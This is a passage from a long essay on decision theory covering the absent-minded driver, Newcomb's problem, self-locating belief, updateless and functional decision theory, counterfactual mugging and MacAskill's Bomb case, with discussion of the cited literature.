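This is highest at about p = 0.53, so the answer is still wrong. The numerator is twice the value of the plan because only trips that reach the second exit pay anything, and the formula counts the payoff of each such trip twice, once at each exit. The denominator is the average number of exits the driver reaches in a night, so dividing by it makes plans that reach fewer exits look better. But the driver is paid once a night, however many exits he reaches.

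The error, then, is to assume that the driver controls both exits while setting his confidence about where he is by counting exits. Aumann and colleagues avoid it by dropping the assumption that he controls the other exit. Schwarz keeps that assumption and changes the confidence, so that each night counts once. At p = 2/3, the driver then gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: he is at the first exit and about to leave, he is at the first exit and about to continue, or he is at the second exit. These are worth 0, 2 and 2, which average 4/3, the plan's expected payoff. If he now varies p at both exits, his expected payoff is again 4p − 3p².

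Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this way of assigning probabilities and warned that it can lose money. In their example, a person has an equal chance of facing one occasion or two, and cannot tell the occasions apart. On each occasion, the person can take a bet that gains $1.10 if the occasion is the only one and loses $1 otherwise. Someone who thinks the single occasion has a probability of one half expects to gain five cents and takes the bet each time. They then gain $1.10 half the time and lose $2 the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents. This person's probability and payoff also don't match, because the probability counts each run of the problem once while the payoff covers only the present bet. If they treat taking the bet now as taking it on both occasions, they calculate the 45-cent loss correctly and refuse.

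Counting exits is the right method when something separate is at stake at each one. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry describe a car that leaves the highway with probability one half at each of two exits, which its passenger can't tell apart. The chance of reaching the end of the highway is 1/4 at the start of the trip, but at an exit the passenger should put it at 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end is a bad purchase at the start and a good one at an exit. Someone who buys a ticket at every exit gains $5 a trip on average, because they hold two tickets whenever the car reaches the end.

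The driver's case therefore neither refutes nor establishes joint choice. A timeless agent who sets p for both exits and evaluates the whole trip gets an expected payoff of 4p − 3p² without needing to ask which exit this is. But an agent who controls only the present exit can follow the same plan.

### Is it reasonable to hold the other exit fixed?

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept this solution as one plausible assumption among several. Aumann and colleagues had called control over both exits a "mysterious psychic process." Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process would make a driver believe that changing his mind here is an isolated event, with no bearing on what he will do later in identical circumstances. Yudkowsky has much the same complaint about Bob, who treats himself as an exception.

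Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a case in which the driver can control the later exit from the earlier one. A program calculates p for him, and at an exit he may either accept its answer or replace the program with one that uses a different, fixed probability from then on. If he is sure that he accepted the answer at any earlier exit, replacing 2/3 with 1/3 again looks worth 9/5 instead of 8/5. But if he is someone who replaces the program, he would have done so at the first exit and would never face the question at the second. So if he faces it, he must be at the first exit, where 2/3 is best. His reasoning is circular, as it was in the version without random draws.

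More seriously, a bad plan can pass the test when the agent considers one exit at a time. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose left or right. The agent gets $10 if both go right, $1 if both go left and nothing if they differ. A copy that expects the other to go left does best by going left too, so "left" is self-consistent. An agent that sets both choices together compares $10 with $1 and goes right. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar case in which a person forgets an earlier move, and an inferior plan passes because changing either move alone doesn't help.

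Aumann and colleagues reply that the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage, before he sets out. That works for someone who had a planning stage, but it is less helpful to an agent who meets Newcomb's problem without having thought about it before, and Yudkowsky's argument is meant for that kind of agent.

The guarantee that the best plan will pass the test can fail when the driver is confused at only one of the exits. The original driver is equally confused at both. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* constructs a counterexample in which the driver recognizes the first exit when he is there but, at the second, cannot tell which one he has reached.

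### "I may be the simulation"

The same method applies to Newcomb's problem. When Andy hears the recording, he can't tell whether it is 8AM or he is the simulation the experimenter ran earlier. If he accounts for this uncertainty, he can reach one-boxing by causal reasoning, without treating two choices as one. Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested versions of this argument in the mid-2000s. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far it extends.

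Suppose Andy thinks he is equally likely to be the simulation or the real Andy. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the experimenter to fill the opaque box, so it is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both. If he is the real Andy, his act has no effect on what is in the box, and taking only one costs him $1,000. On average, taking one box is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

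One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the probability that he is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

The calculation assumes that a simulated Andy would want the real Andy to get the money. If each instance cared only about its own money, the simulation would have no reason to get the box filled for the real Andy.

Cooper and colleagues also apply the argument to less accurate predictors. Suppose the Predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only one box. This Predictor is right 75% of the time. The real agent always makes a choice, and half the time a simulation does too. As with the driver, people can disagree about how to count these choices. The probability of being a simulation is 1/3 if we count instances and 1/4 if we count runs of the problem. One-boxing has the higher expected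 payoff in both cases, by about $333,000 and $249,000 respectively.

If the Predictor doesn't run a simulation, the argument needs a further premise. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the forecast anyway, because anything sure to match its act may deserve the same treatment as an exact copy. This is much more speculative. Andy has a clear reason to wonder whether he is a running copy of himself, but that reason doesn't extend to a forecast written on paper, because the forecast can't think.

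The method has the same structure as Aumann and colleagues' solution for the driver. The agent affects either the physical act or the prediction, depending on which instance it is. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with Yudkowsky's approach, in which the agent affects both at once. One-boxing therefore doesn't require joint choice. An agent who rejects step 6 can still take one box, as long as it is unsure enough about which instance it is.

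### How far the causal route goes

Cooper and colleagues next ask whether an agent can always find beliefs about its location that make causal reasoning agree with the best plan. A plan here assigns a probability to each act, since the agent has only one situation to respond to. The behavior of other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, may depend on this plan. A plan is *ex ante* optimal if it is best when judged in advance, taking that dependence into account. It passes the causal test if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it when the agent can change only one act at one place.

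The answer varies with the kind of dependence:

| How the rest of the world depends on the agent's plan | How the agent models its position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the agent | It may be any of the copies | Every *ex ante* optimal plan passes |
| A rule applied to a fixed number of sampled acts | It may be any of the simulations that supply the samples | Every *ex ante* optimal plan passes |
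| Any continuous dependence | A series of simulation models that become more and more accurate | Some series of passing plans approaches the optimal ones |
| Any differentiable dependence | A model that is accurate for small changes of plan | Every *ex ante* optimal plan passes |

The response is "continuous" if a tiny change in the plan never makes it jump, and "differentiable" if it also has a definite rate of change everywhere. For differentiable dependence, Cooper and colleagues also give a method that doesn't imagine any simulations. It weights the agent's belief that it is in a given position by how strongly what happens there depends on the agent's plan.

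Apart from the continuous case, where the agent relies on approximations, the theorems describe exactly which plans pass. Write π for the plan, u for the utility and a for an act. Then π passes if and only if, for every a,

∂E(u | π)/∂π(a) ≤ 0

This means that shifting a little probability toward any act would not raise the plan's expected utility to first order. The best plan always meets this condition, because otherwise a small shift would improve it. Other plans can meet it too, because the condition concerns only small changes.

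One of their examples shows how bad these other plans can be. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are under arrest, and each must decide whether to cooperate by refusing to testify. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, then makes the decision twice. She counts as cooperating only if she refuses both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does and 0 if only Dorothea does. Each time Theodora decides, it is as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns a probability of 6/7 to being a simulation.

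Three plans pass this test. The best plan available is for Dorothea to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. Never cooperating is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is worth about 1.68, the least of any plan, yet if she expected to follow it, causal reasoning would give her no reason to change it. An agent who chose one plan for all seven instances would compare the three values and pick the first.

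Cooper and colleagues also establish two limits on the approach. First, if the dependence is discontinuous, there are problems in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the best plan pass in every case. A Predictor who fills the box only for agents certain to take one box would respond discontinuously, because the slightest chance of two-boxing changes the forecast completely. Second, the results require the instances to make their random draws independently once the plans are settled. This condition fails if, for example, two copies consult the same random number, so that their acts always match even though each is unpredictable.

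Beliefs about location can therefore reproduce the results of joint choice in many problems, but not all. Even where the method works, it classes the best plan as acceptable but doesn't identify which of the acceptable plans is best.

### The difficulty of finding the best plan

Comparing all the plans to find the best one can be very hard. The driver has only one number to choose. When an agent faces many situations and forgets many things, the value of a plan becomes a long polynomial in many probabilities, and the agent has to find the polynomial's maximum.

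Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that this task is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow. It remains hard even if the agent only needs to know, within a fixed margin of error, whether any plan reaches a given payoff. When the researchers gave such problems to Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimizer, it finished only the tiny ones.

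They therefore look for plans that pass the causal test, which they call CDT equilibria. To test a plan, the agent imagines changing one act on one occasion while keeping the rest of the plan in place. The effect of this change corresponds to the slope of the polynomial, so a computer can start anywhere and move uphill until the ground is level. On 61 test problems, Tewolde and colleagues compared the usual uphill method, projected gradient descent, with regret matching, which shifts probability toward acts that would have done better so far. Regret matching was consistently faster, often by orders of magnitude, and found plans that were at least as good.

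Some of their test problems involve AI agents that developers examine in simulated environments before release. This examination is informative only if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world and can't remember whether it has already been in a simulation. Such an agent is in the same position as Andy when he hears the recording.

An intermediate task between these two is to find what *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls an EDT equilibrium. Here the agent considers each situation separately, changing its response on every occasion when that situation arises while holding its responses to other situations fixed. Finding an EDT equilibrium to high precision belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than the class for CDT equilibria. If a rougher answer will do and each situation offers only a limited number of acts,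 both kinds are fairly easy to find.

These results mean that an agent with limited computing power may have to settle for a plan that no single change would improve, even if it accepts that one decision determines what all its instances do. They don't show that joint choice is a mistake, since a correct standard can be hard to meet.

### Who is choosing?

So far, the driver and Andy have both been described as people who wonder where they are. This may be the main reason joint choice seems strange, since one person in one place has to decide what happens somewhere else.

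Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, accepts the strange idea that an agent can control what a distant copy of it does. He imagines a deterministic AI system and a perfect copy, far apart, receiving exactly the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself. Under CDT, both should take the $1,000, because neither can causally affect what the other does. Carlsmith thinks this is "totally crazy," because the two will certainly do the same thing. If one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence will appear on the other's, and in that sense each controls the other.

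He also says that uncertainty about "where your algorithm is" can't save CDT. Each of his twins wants money only for itself, so whichever twin it is, taking the money gains it $1,000 and sending the million benefits someone else. But if both instances care about the same twin's money, an agent that gives even odds to being that twin or the copy calculates a $499,500 advantage for sending the million, the same advantage Andy calculated for taking one box. The causal argument for sending the million therefore depends on the instances sharing a goal, whereas joint choice works even when they don't.

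Carlsmith's word "control" can be misleading, though. The calculator on Neptune doesn't control the one in Mongolia, and the twins have equal claims to control each other. It is more natural to say that one computation fixes both results. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov proposes thinking of the agent as the algorithm, which acts through its instances, instead of as one instance that controls the rest.

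Nesov argues that this is more than a choice of words, because a decision can also determine which instances exist. He imagines rooms numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, in which copies of an agent write a whole number on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if its number is within 1 of the number written. If the algorithm writes 2, rooms 1, 2 and 3 are occupied. If it writes 7, all five rooms are empty. It is hard to describe the second outcome as brought about by an instance in one of the rooms, since no such instance would exist.

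If the algorithm is the one choosing, step 6 is almost trivial, because supposing a different output means supposing it everywhere the algorithm runs. This also means that a joint choice settles only what the shared algorithm computes. Two people who work through the same simple calculation may be running one procedure for that problem, but nobody would expect them to draw the same picture.

A causal theorist can still ask why Andy should regard himself as the algorithm. Identifying Andy with his algorithm makes joint choice part of what "Andy" means, so someone who rejected step 6 will reject the identification for the same reasons.

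### A decision that comes early

Another possibility is that the agent's decision, understood as an ordinary mental event, settles both the act and the forecast. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues on this basis that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976.

Spohn separates the decision from the act that carries it out. In his diagram for Newcomb's problem, the decision comes before the forecast and causes both it and the act:

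**Forecast ← Decision → Act**

All the arrows in Spohn's diagram represent ordinary causation. If the agent's decision helps cause the forecast, an agent who cares about effects should decide to take one box, and then do so when the boxes appear. Spohn contrasts this with an earlier diagram by Eells, in which an unknown factor causes the forecast and influences the decision. In that diagram the decision has no effect on the forecast, so the agent should take both boxes.

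Spohn explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if a brain scanner finds at midnight that they intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make them ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The reward doesn't depend on whether they actually drink it. By noon they will have no reason to, which seems to make it impossible to form the intention honestly. Spohn answers that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. The person should decide before midnight to drink the toxin, since this causes the scanner to record the intention, and should then drink it without reconsidering.

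Spohn's theory still allows smoking in his version of the smoking lesion problem, where the desire to smoke doesn't cause the cancer. He says that if the desire caused cancer by some separate route, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

In Spohn's account, one event controls both the act and the forecast, without any abstract computations. The timing is harder to explain in Newcomb's problem than in the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks for an early decision, because the agent may hear about the boxes only after the Predictor has finished. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, much as people have beliefs about whether there are polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. *Unboxing the Concepts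 in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal diagram, and presents this as closer to Nozick's story.

The comparison with beliefs partly supports Spohn, since a person can have a settled tendency to answer a question in a certain way before considering it, and a Predictor could detect that tendency. But Andy, deliberating at 8AM, wants to know what to decide now, and hearing that he decided before 7AM doesn't help him much. If he had no settled tendency at that time, no early decision influenced the forecast, and Spohn's reason for taking one box no longer applies. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need an early decision, since the experimenter can run Andy's procedure before Andy has made up his mind.

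## Does the agent choose an act or a whole policy?

Andy and the simulation receive the same input. The problem is harder when instances receive different information, or when what an agent sees depends on a forecast of how it would respond. The agent could then choose the best act given what it has observed, or choose the best policy and follow it even where doing so leaves it worse off.

In TDT as Yudkowsky first stated it, the agent picks one output in light of what it already knows, including anything it has just seen, though people often describe TDT as a theory about choosing policies. Choosing policies came with updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) and revised in 2010. The two theories give the same advice in the standard Newcomb's problem but different advice in another problem from 2009.

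### Paying after a lost coin toss

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a Predictor known to be honest tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and then asks the agent for $100. The agent will get nothing in return for paying. The Predictor explains that it would have given the agent $10,000 after heads if it had predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
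|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the agent would much rather have the paying policy. After tails, it can only lose $100.

When the Predictor asks for money after tails, the output of the agent's procedure settles both its reply and the forecast the Predictor would have used after heads. Someone who accepts step 6 of the argument for one-boxing should let the two vary together. But this isn't enough to make the agent pay. An agent that has updated on seeing tails gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 offered after heads adds nothing to the value of paying. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the forecast affects a box that the agent is about to open.

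Yudkowsky discussed a version with $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake in 2009. He thought the agent should obviously pay, but admitted he had no general theory that gave that answer. By the time the Predictor asks, the agent knows it isn't getting the million. He wanted it to decide as if it didn't know how the coin had landed, but couldn't express this formally. He also limited TDT to cases where others' behavior depends only on the agent's choice in the situation it is actually in.

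According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, while TDT's answer "seems undefined." The disagreement is about an offer that comes only once. If the agent expected the same offer repeatedly, even a causal decision theorist could pay now to improve the next forecast.

### Deciding without updating

Dai wrote up his own theory because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S at various points, and every call with input X returns the same Y. The choice of Y also settles the result of any other procedure that must logically match S. Like TDT, this theory involves joint choice, but it models the world as a program instead of a causal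 diagram.

The agent may not know which program describes its world, so it considers a list of them and has a utility function over the ways they might all run. It also needs what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition," a subroutine that estimates how the programs would run if S returned a given output. Dai left open how to build one. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

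EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is one possible history of all the programs, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the agent were to return Y on receiving X. The agent multiplies each history's probability by its utility, adds up the results, and returns the Y with the highest total.

The formula uses X only to identify the output under consideration. The agent doesn't use it to rule out histories, so in Nesov's problem, heads keeps its weight of one half even after the agent sees tails. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to the chance that the Predictor forecasts payment and hands over the $10,000 after heads is also worth $50. The agent will therefore pay if doing so raises that chance by more than one percentage point, so the Predictor can be far from perfect.

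An agent like this can still take evidence into account, as Dai shows with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent predicts the probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Its best prediction is 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two, exactly as if it had updated in the usual way. The prediction it makes after one red ball affects its score only in runs that start with a red ball, so the best prediction to choose in advance is the one that is best for those runs.

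So the agent can still learn from what it sees. Its choices differ from those of an updating agent only when its response in one situation affects how well it does in others.

### Two numbered copies

The first version of UDT still had the agent choose a single output for the input it received. Dai had assumed that choosing each output this way would produce the best policy, but in 2010 he found a counterexample. A Predictor copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

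Suppose copy 1 believes that if it chooses A, copy 2 will too. By symmetry, choosing B would mean both choose B, so neither option seems to be worth anything. Now suppose copy 1 believes copy 2 will do the opposite. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

Joint choice doesn't say which belief is right, because the copies have different inputs.

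Dai's solution, which he called UDT1.1, is for each copy to put its number aside and compare the possible maps from inputs to outputs:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

In McAllister's notation, the agent now looks for the map f that maximizes

EU(f) = the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

Only after finding the best map does it look up its own input and return the corresponding output.

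Two of the maps tie for best, so the copies must also break the tie in the same way, which they will do if their shared code contains a fixed rule, such as taking the first map in alphabetical order. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. If each copy tossed its own coin to pick a map, they would succeed only half the time. A fixed rule for breaking ties between acts would not help, since "choose A if indifferent" sends both copies to A.

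The problem would remain without the tie. Suppose the copies got $20 each when copy 1 chose A and copy 2 chose B, and $10 each for the reverse. One map would then be best, but a copy that considered only its own output would still have no clear way to work out what the other would do.

Dai thought TDT probably had the same fault, though he said he didn't understand it well enough to be sure. Like his first version, FDT's main formula selects a single output without updating.

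| Theory | Does the agent update on what it sees before comparing options? | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| TDT, as first stated | Yes | One output |
| UDT, first version | No | One output for the input received |
| FDT, main formula | No | One output for the input received |
| UDT1.1 | No | A whole map from inputs to outputs |

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A single agent can face the same difficulty when it can see into both boxes. In the usual version of this problem, the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. An agent who sees the million and takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000. CDT recommends taking both, and so does EDT, because the agent already knows what is in the large box and its choice gives no further evidence about it.

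Yudkowsky and Soares recommend leaving the $1,000 behind. They argue that a good Predictor will foresee that followers of CDT and EDT would take both boxes, so these agents will almost always find the large box empty, while followers of FDT will almost always find it full. Schwarz points out that this advice is strange for someone who is looking at the money, because FDT treats the fact that the agent can see the million as irrelevant.

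Gary Drescher devised a stricter version, in which the Predictor fills the box only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box *whether it saw the box full or empty*. Its forecasts are wrong 1% of the time. The agent has four policies:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $10,990 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |
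| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

Suppose the agent expects to take both boxes whether it sees a full box or an empty one. Changing only its response to a full box would lower its average from $11,000 to $10,990, and changing only its response to an empty one would lower it to $10,010. If it considers one response at a time, it has no reason to change either, even though changing both would gain it $979,000. The absent-minded driver's problem raised a similar worry, that checking one change at a time can fail to show that a plan is bad. An agent that compares whole policies avoids this problem because it also considers changing both responses together.

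### Policies without joint choice

An agent can choose policies without accepting joint choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the idea of choosing whole policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, among others, and illustrate it with a blackmail case. A researcher has a computer virus that, once released, will cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher can predict what the agent will do from its source code and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

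Once the virus has been released, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that updates on its release will pay. The researcher can foresee this, so that agent receives the demand, while an agent whose policy is to refuse never does.

Before the researcher reads the code, a causal decision theorist could arrive at the second policy by choosing the one with the best effects. But if the researcher already has a copy of the original code, nothing the agent decides now can affect the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even a causal theorist who chooses whole policies would pay in this case. To refuse, the agent must also treat its own choice and the one the researcher predicts as outputs of the same algorithm. TDT does treat them this way, but it chooses single acts rather than whole policies.

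Their general argument for choosing policies is that an agent who does so can always adopt the policy of acting like an updating agent, but an updating agent can't always imitate an agent that chooses policies. Judged in advance, the best policy is therefore never worse than updating, and sometimes it is better. A critic can accept this and still doubt that an agent should follow the advance judgment once it knows what has happened.

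### A bomb in plain sight

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) presses this doubt in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast its choice. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast that the agent would take Right, and put nothing in Left otherwise. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. Her note says that she forecast Right and so put the bomb in Left.

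The agent is also the last person in the universe and will never face another forecast, so its choice can't improve its reputation or prepare it for later cases. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's procedure returned "Left," the simulation would have returned it too, the predictor would almost certainly have omitted the bomb, and the agent would have saved $100.

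Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left on seeing the bomb carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while taking Right always costs $100. An ordinary expected-value calculation therefore favors Left unless burning to death is worse for the agent than losing $10²⁶. But the agent makes its choice when it can already see the bomb.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should take the act with the highest payoff. Taking Left violates this principle. He adds that a similar principle would apply to an agent who was only nearly certain.

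### Replies to the Bomb case

Abram Demski, who defends FDT, answered MacAskill that the right measure is expected utility, calculated from the probabilities that define the problem. By that measure, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who takes Left does better than one who takes Right. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. He also argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. If MacAskill had said only that Left kills and Right costs $100, with no predictor, FDT would recommend Right. But MacAskill gave the predictor's error rate, so the problem also includes all the other cases, where Left is free.

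The comparison with the gambler is weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, whereas the agent in Bomb learns of its bad luck and then has to act on it. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, gives a closer parallel. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin that wins the agent $2 or loses it $1, but pays only agents that it predicts would pay if they lost. Once the agent has lost, it is certain of its situation, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires it to keep the dollar. An agent who follows that principle can never collect its winnings, and so misses an average gain of 50 cents a bet. This is counterfactual mugging with lower stakes. MacAskill can still say that keeping the dollar is the right thing to do once the agent has lost.

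MacAskill had also argued against judging by earlier probabilities. In his example, an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and found that it prefers hummus. He says that by its old beliefs, it should still choose avocado. Demski convincingly replies to this example that the agent is choosing among policies, and that even by the old beliefs, "take whichever you turn out to like" is better than "always take avocado". Dai's urn works in the same way.

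A different reply depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill did not specify. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake. The best policy is then to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, so UDT gives the same advice as MacAskill. They conflict only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb and a note.

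In that case, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. Suppose it cares about what happens to the real agent, even if it is the simulation itself. If it expects to take Left on seeing a bomb, then the simulation always sees one and the real agent almost never does. An agent that sees a bomb is therefore almost certainly the simulation, and by taking Left it keeps the bomb out of the real agent's box. If it expects to take Right, both instances will almost always see a bomb, so it has about an even chance of being the real agent, and taking Left is a terrible risk. Both plans are self-consistent, so the agent can't choose between them just by considering which instance it might be. It has to compare the two plans as a whole to get a reason for taking Left.

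An agent that cares only about the instance it happens to be has a simpler argument for Right. If it is the simulation, its choice affects nothing it cares about, and if it is real, choosing Left will kill it. One commenter notes that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function is defined over whole histories of the world and doesn't mark any instance in them as "me." The commenter counts this against UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly have such values.

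Some of the horror comes from the size of the numbers, since people are bad at weighing tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Another commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right $100. Taking Left on seeing the fine now seems less mad, but the objection still applies, because the agent knowingly pays $900 more than it has to.

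Defenders of Left have to accept that a rational agent may knowingly burn to death because its policy does well in cases it knows are not its own. Those who insist on Guaranteed Payoffs have to accept that a rational agent keeps its $100 after tails and takes both transparent boxes when it sees the million, and that such an agent will therefore seldom see it. MacAskill accepts that the best kind of agent to be may sometimes perform the wrong act. Demski gives a clear measure by which Left is the best policy, but no reason for the agent facing the bomb to adopt that measure if it doesn't already.

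### Does the standard problem need policies?

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent receives the same input whatever the Predictor has forecast, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. TDT, FDT and both versions of UDT recommend taking one box because of joint choice, meaning that one decision settles every instance of the choice at once.

The Bomb case is therefore no objection to step 6. A one-boxer can accept joint choice, update on everything it sees, and take Right when there is a bomb in Left. The drawback is that such an agent would take one box when the large box is closed and both when it can see the million. In the transparent version, it would do better if it couldn't see what was in the large box.

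A recent experiment also used the standard version. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that can treat several models of its environment as possible without assigning probabilities to them. It chooses the policy whose worst expected result is best. Their Newcomb test put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A policy here is simply a probability p of taking one box, like the driver's probability of continuing at an exit. The Predictor reads the policy, and if its accuracy is R, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

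p(2R − 1) + (1 − R)

The opaque box adds $10 times this probability to the average payoff, and the agent collects the extra $1 with probability 1 − p. The policy is therefore worth

11 − 10R + p(20R − 11)

When R is above 0.55, the payoff rises with p, so the agent should always take one box, and below 0.55 it should always take both. At R = 0.9, for example, one-boxing pays $9 on average and two-boxing $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward.

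Aryal and colleagues contrast their agent with one that follows EDT, which also takes one box but, in their view, for the wrong reason. Because both agents act the same way, this test can't distinguish them. It also doesn't test the agent's caution about unknown environments, because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the Predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on p. As they acknowledge, this left the agent nothing to learn. An agent that had to learn from rewards might do worse. They cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, in such problems, agents that learn by estimating each act's value can settle only on ratifiable policies and may never reach the best policy.

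## Can an agent compare options when only one of them is logically possible?

Andy's procedure is deterministic, so it can return only one answer to Newcomb's problem. If that answer is "one box," it is logically impossible for the procedure to return "both boxes," just as it is for 678 × 987 to equal 669,168. Yet step 7 of the argument for one-boxing assigns a value of $1,000 to returning "both boxes," and Andy takes one box because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An agent that chooses among policies has the same problem, since its code can select only one of the policies it compares.

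### "Not known to be impossible"

Yudkowsky accepts this in the last section of the 2010 paper. But he argues that the timeless agent, unlike Bob, doesn't yet know which of the worlds it imagines are impossible. Even if it can guess its decision, it doesn't know that decision as a logical fact as long as it allows any chance, however small, that more thought will change its mind.

Yudkowsky also concedes that no observation can show which theory describes these worlds correctly. EDT, CDT and TDT differ on what would have followed from decisions the agent didn't make, and nobody ever observes those consequences.

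Being unsure what it will do does help an agent in one way, because it avoids a division by zero. EDT uses the probability of B given A, which is P(B and A) divided by P(A). Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is certain it won't do A has P(A) = 0, so it divides zero by zero.

But being unsure doesn't tell the agent what else to suppose along with the act. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two acts and would take the better one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. If it takes the better act, it should conclude that it has been damaged, and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The better act may therefore look worse. The agent evaluates that act wrongly even though the act is possible and the agent hasn't ruled it out.

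Surgery avoids this mistake because it cuts the arrow from the cosmic rays to the act. TDT can likewise ignore whatever would normally have produced an unusual output, but it must then specify what would follow from an output the procedure can't return.

### Conditionals that are all true

Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible "if" part a counterpossible. The usual theory of conditionals, from Stalnaker and Lewis, handles counterpossibles badly. As Kment states the theory in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, "if A were so, O would be so" is true when O holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. The closest worlds are, roughly, the ones most like ours.

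If A holds in no possible world, nothing can count against the conditional "if A, then O," so it is true whatever O is. Similarly, a teacher with no students can truthfully report that all of them passed. Suppose Andy's procedure in fact returns "one box." Then it is true that if it returned "both boxes," Andy would receive $1,000. It is also true that if it returned "both boxes," he would receive $1,001,000, and that if it did, he would receive nothing, so he can't use conditionals like these to rank his options.

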